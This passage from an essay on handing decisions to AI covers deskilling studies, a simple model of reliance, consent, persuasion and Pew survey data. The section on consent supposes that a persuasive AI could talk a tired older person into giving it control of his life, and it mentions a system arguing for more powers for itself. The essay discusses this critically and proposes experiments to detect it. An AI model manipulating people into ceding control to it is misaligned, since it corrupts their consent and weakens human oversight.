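Experienced professionals can lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. Their hospitals had introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared two periods and did not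 assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a change in the patients could account for some of the drop. If AI caused most of it, a few months were enough to affect doctors who had each done more than 2,000 of these examinations.

McCord also cites Becker and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24%. This is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it doesn't show that the programmers had become worse at programming.

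Whether a loss of skill leads to worse decisions depends on how often people have to manage without the machine. Suppose that a man decides well 80% of the time on his own, the machine decides well 90% of the time, and after years of relying on it he manages only 65% without it. If the machine is available for a share a of his decisions, his overall rate is

0.9a + 0.65(1 − a),

which is higher than 80% when a is above 0.6. Someone who has the machine for nine decisions in ten gets 87.5% of them right, so he is better off by this measure even though his own judgement has declined. People gave up mental arithmetic for calculators on similar grounds. The calculation leaves out two of McCord's worries, which are that the man has become worse at noticing when the machine goes wrong, and that being a good judge of his own life may be valuable in itself.

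The decisions that McCord and Mill cared most about often have no right answer, unlike maths exams and bowel examinations. More people are asking LLMs to settle personal questions, which is evidence of growing reliance but not of worsening judgement. Researchers could test whether reliance worsens judgement by giving a random half of a group a personal AI adviser for a year, then taking it away and asking everyone to make realistic choices. One choice might include a pension plan that is worse than another in every respect, to see who notices.

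People also have limited time and attention. A woman who lets a machine pick her insurance may spend the evening thinking about whether to change careers, which exercises her judgement much more. Mill thought it absurd for people to live as though nobody had learned anything before they were born. His argument therefore counts much more strongly against handing over decisions that shape a life than against handing over the choice of insurance.

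### Consent to a persuasive machine

The simplest way to give a machine authority would be to get the person's consent. If the older man agreed to let the care system decide when it was too icy to go out, that agreement would answer Estlund's question. Parry could accept this too, since a person who controls how others may use his good can give permission as well as refuse it. Sunstein's engines rely on a weaker kind of consent, in which people keep the default unless they object.

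A person's consent to an AI's control is less convincing if the AI persuaded them to give it. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity. Nobody in these experiments was asked to hand over control of their lives, but a system that can persuade strangers to donate might also be able to persuade a tired old man to let it control his front door.

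Persuasion doesn't always undermine consent. A doctor who explains an operation well may convince a frightened patient to have it, and the patient's agreement is better for being informed. But the same skill could get people to agree to almost anything. An experiment could detect this. Suppose a system argues for moving into care with one group of people and against it with a similar group, and 65% of the first group then agree to move, compared with 20% of the second. At least 45% of people would have given whichever answer the system argued for, so their agreement would be better evidence of the system's instructions than of what they want.

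If the two figures were 42 and 38, the family could trust a yes much more. They could also ask someone with nothing to gain to explain the choice, and let the man change his mind after a week away from the system. A developer could help by forbidding the system to argue for more powers for itself.

The ability to withdraw consent protects people against bad agreements, as long as they can still use it. Someone who has relied on a machine for ten years may find it hard to stop, even if stopping takes one click. Nobody could withdraw from the AI Nanny. Even if every adult alive voted for it, most of the people it governed over its 200 years would be born after the vote.

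### What people would hand over

Surveys suggest that people distinguish between kinds of decision much as Raz did. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. About three-quarters said it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and large majorities said the same of detecting financial crime and developing medicines. But about two-thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three-quarters wanted it to play none in advising people about their faith in God.

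People probably think AI predicts storms better than romantic relationships, so their answers to Pew don't show whether they object because they think AI is inaccurate or because they don't want it involved at all. Pew also asked about "a role" for AI, which could mean anything from offering a suggestion to making the final decision, so someone who accepts a small role for AI in medicine has not agreed to let it choose their treatment.

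Many respondents shared McCord's worry. About 40% expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions, while 19% expected it to make them better.

Attitudes also depend on whether people have seen what a machine produces, as Meincke and colleagues found with moral advice. But participants in that experiment were choosing between advisers, and would have kept the decision whichever they chose. To learn which decisions people would give up, researchers would have to ask them whether they would accept a machine's choice that they disagreed with and could not reverse.
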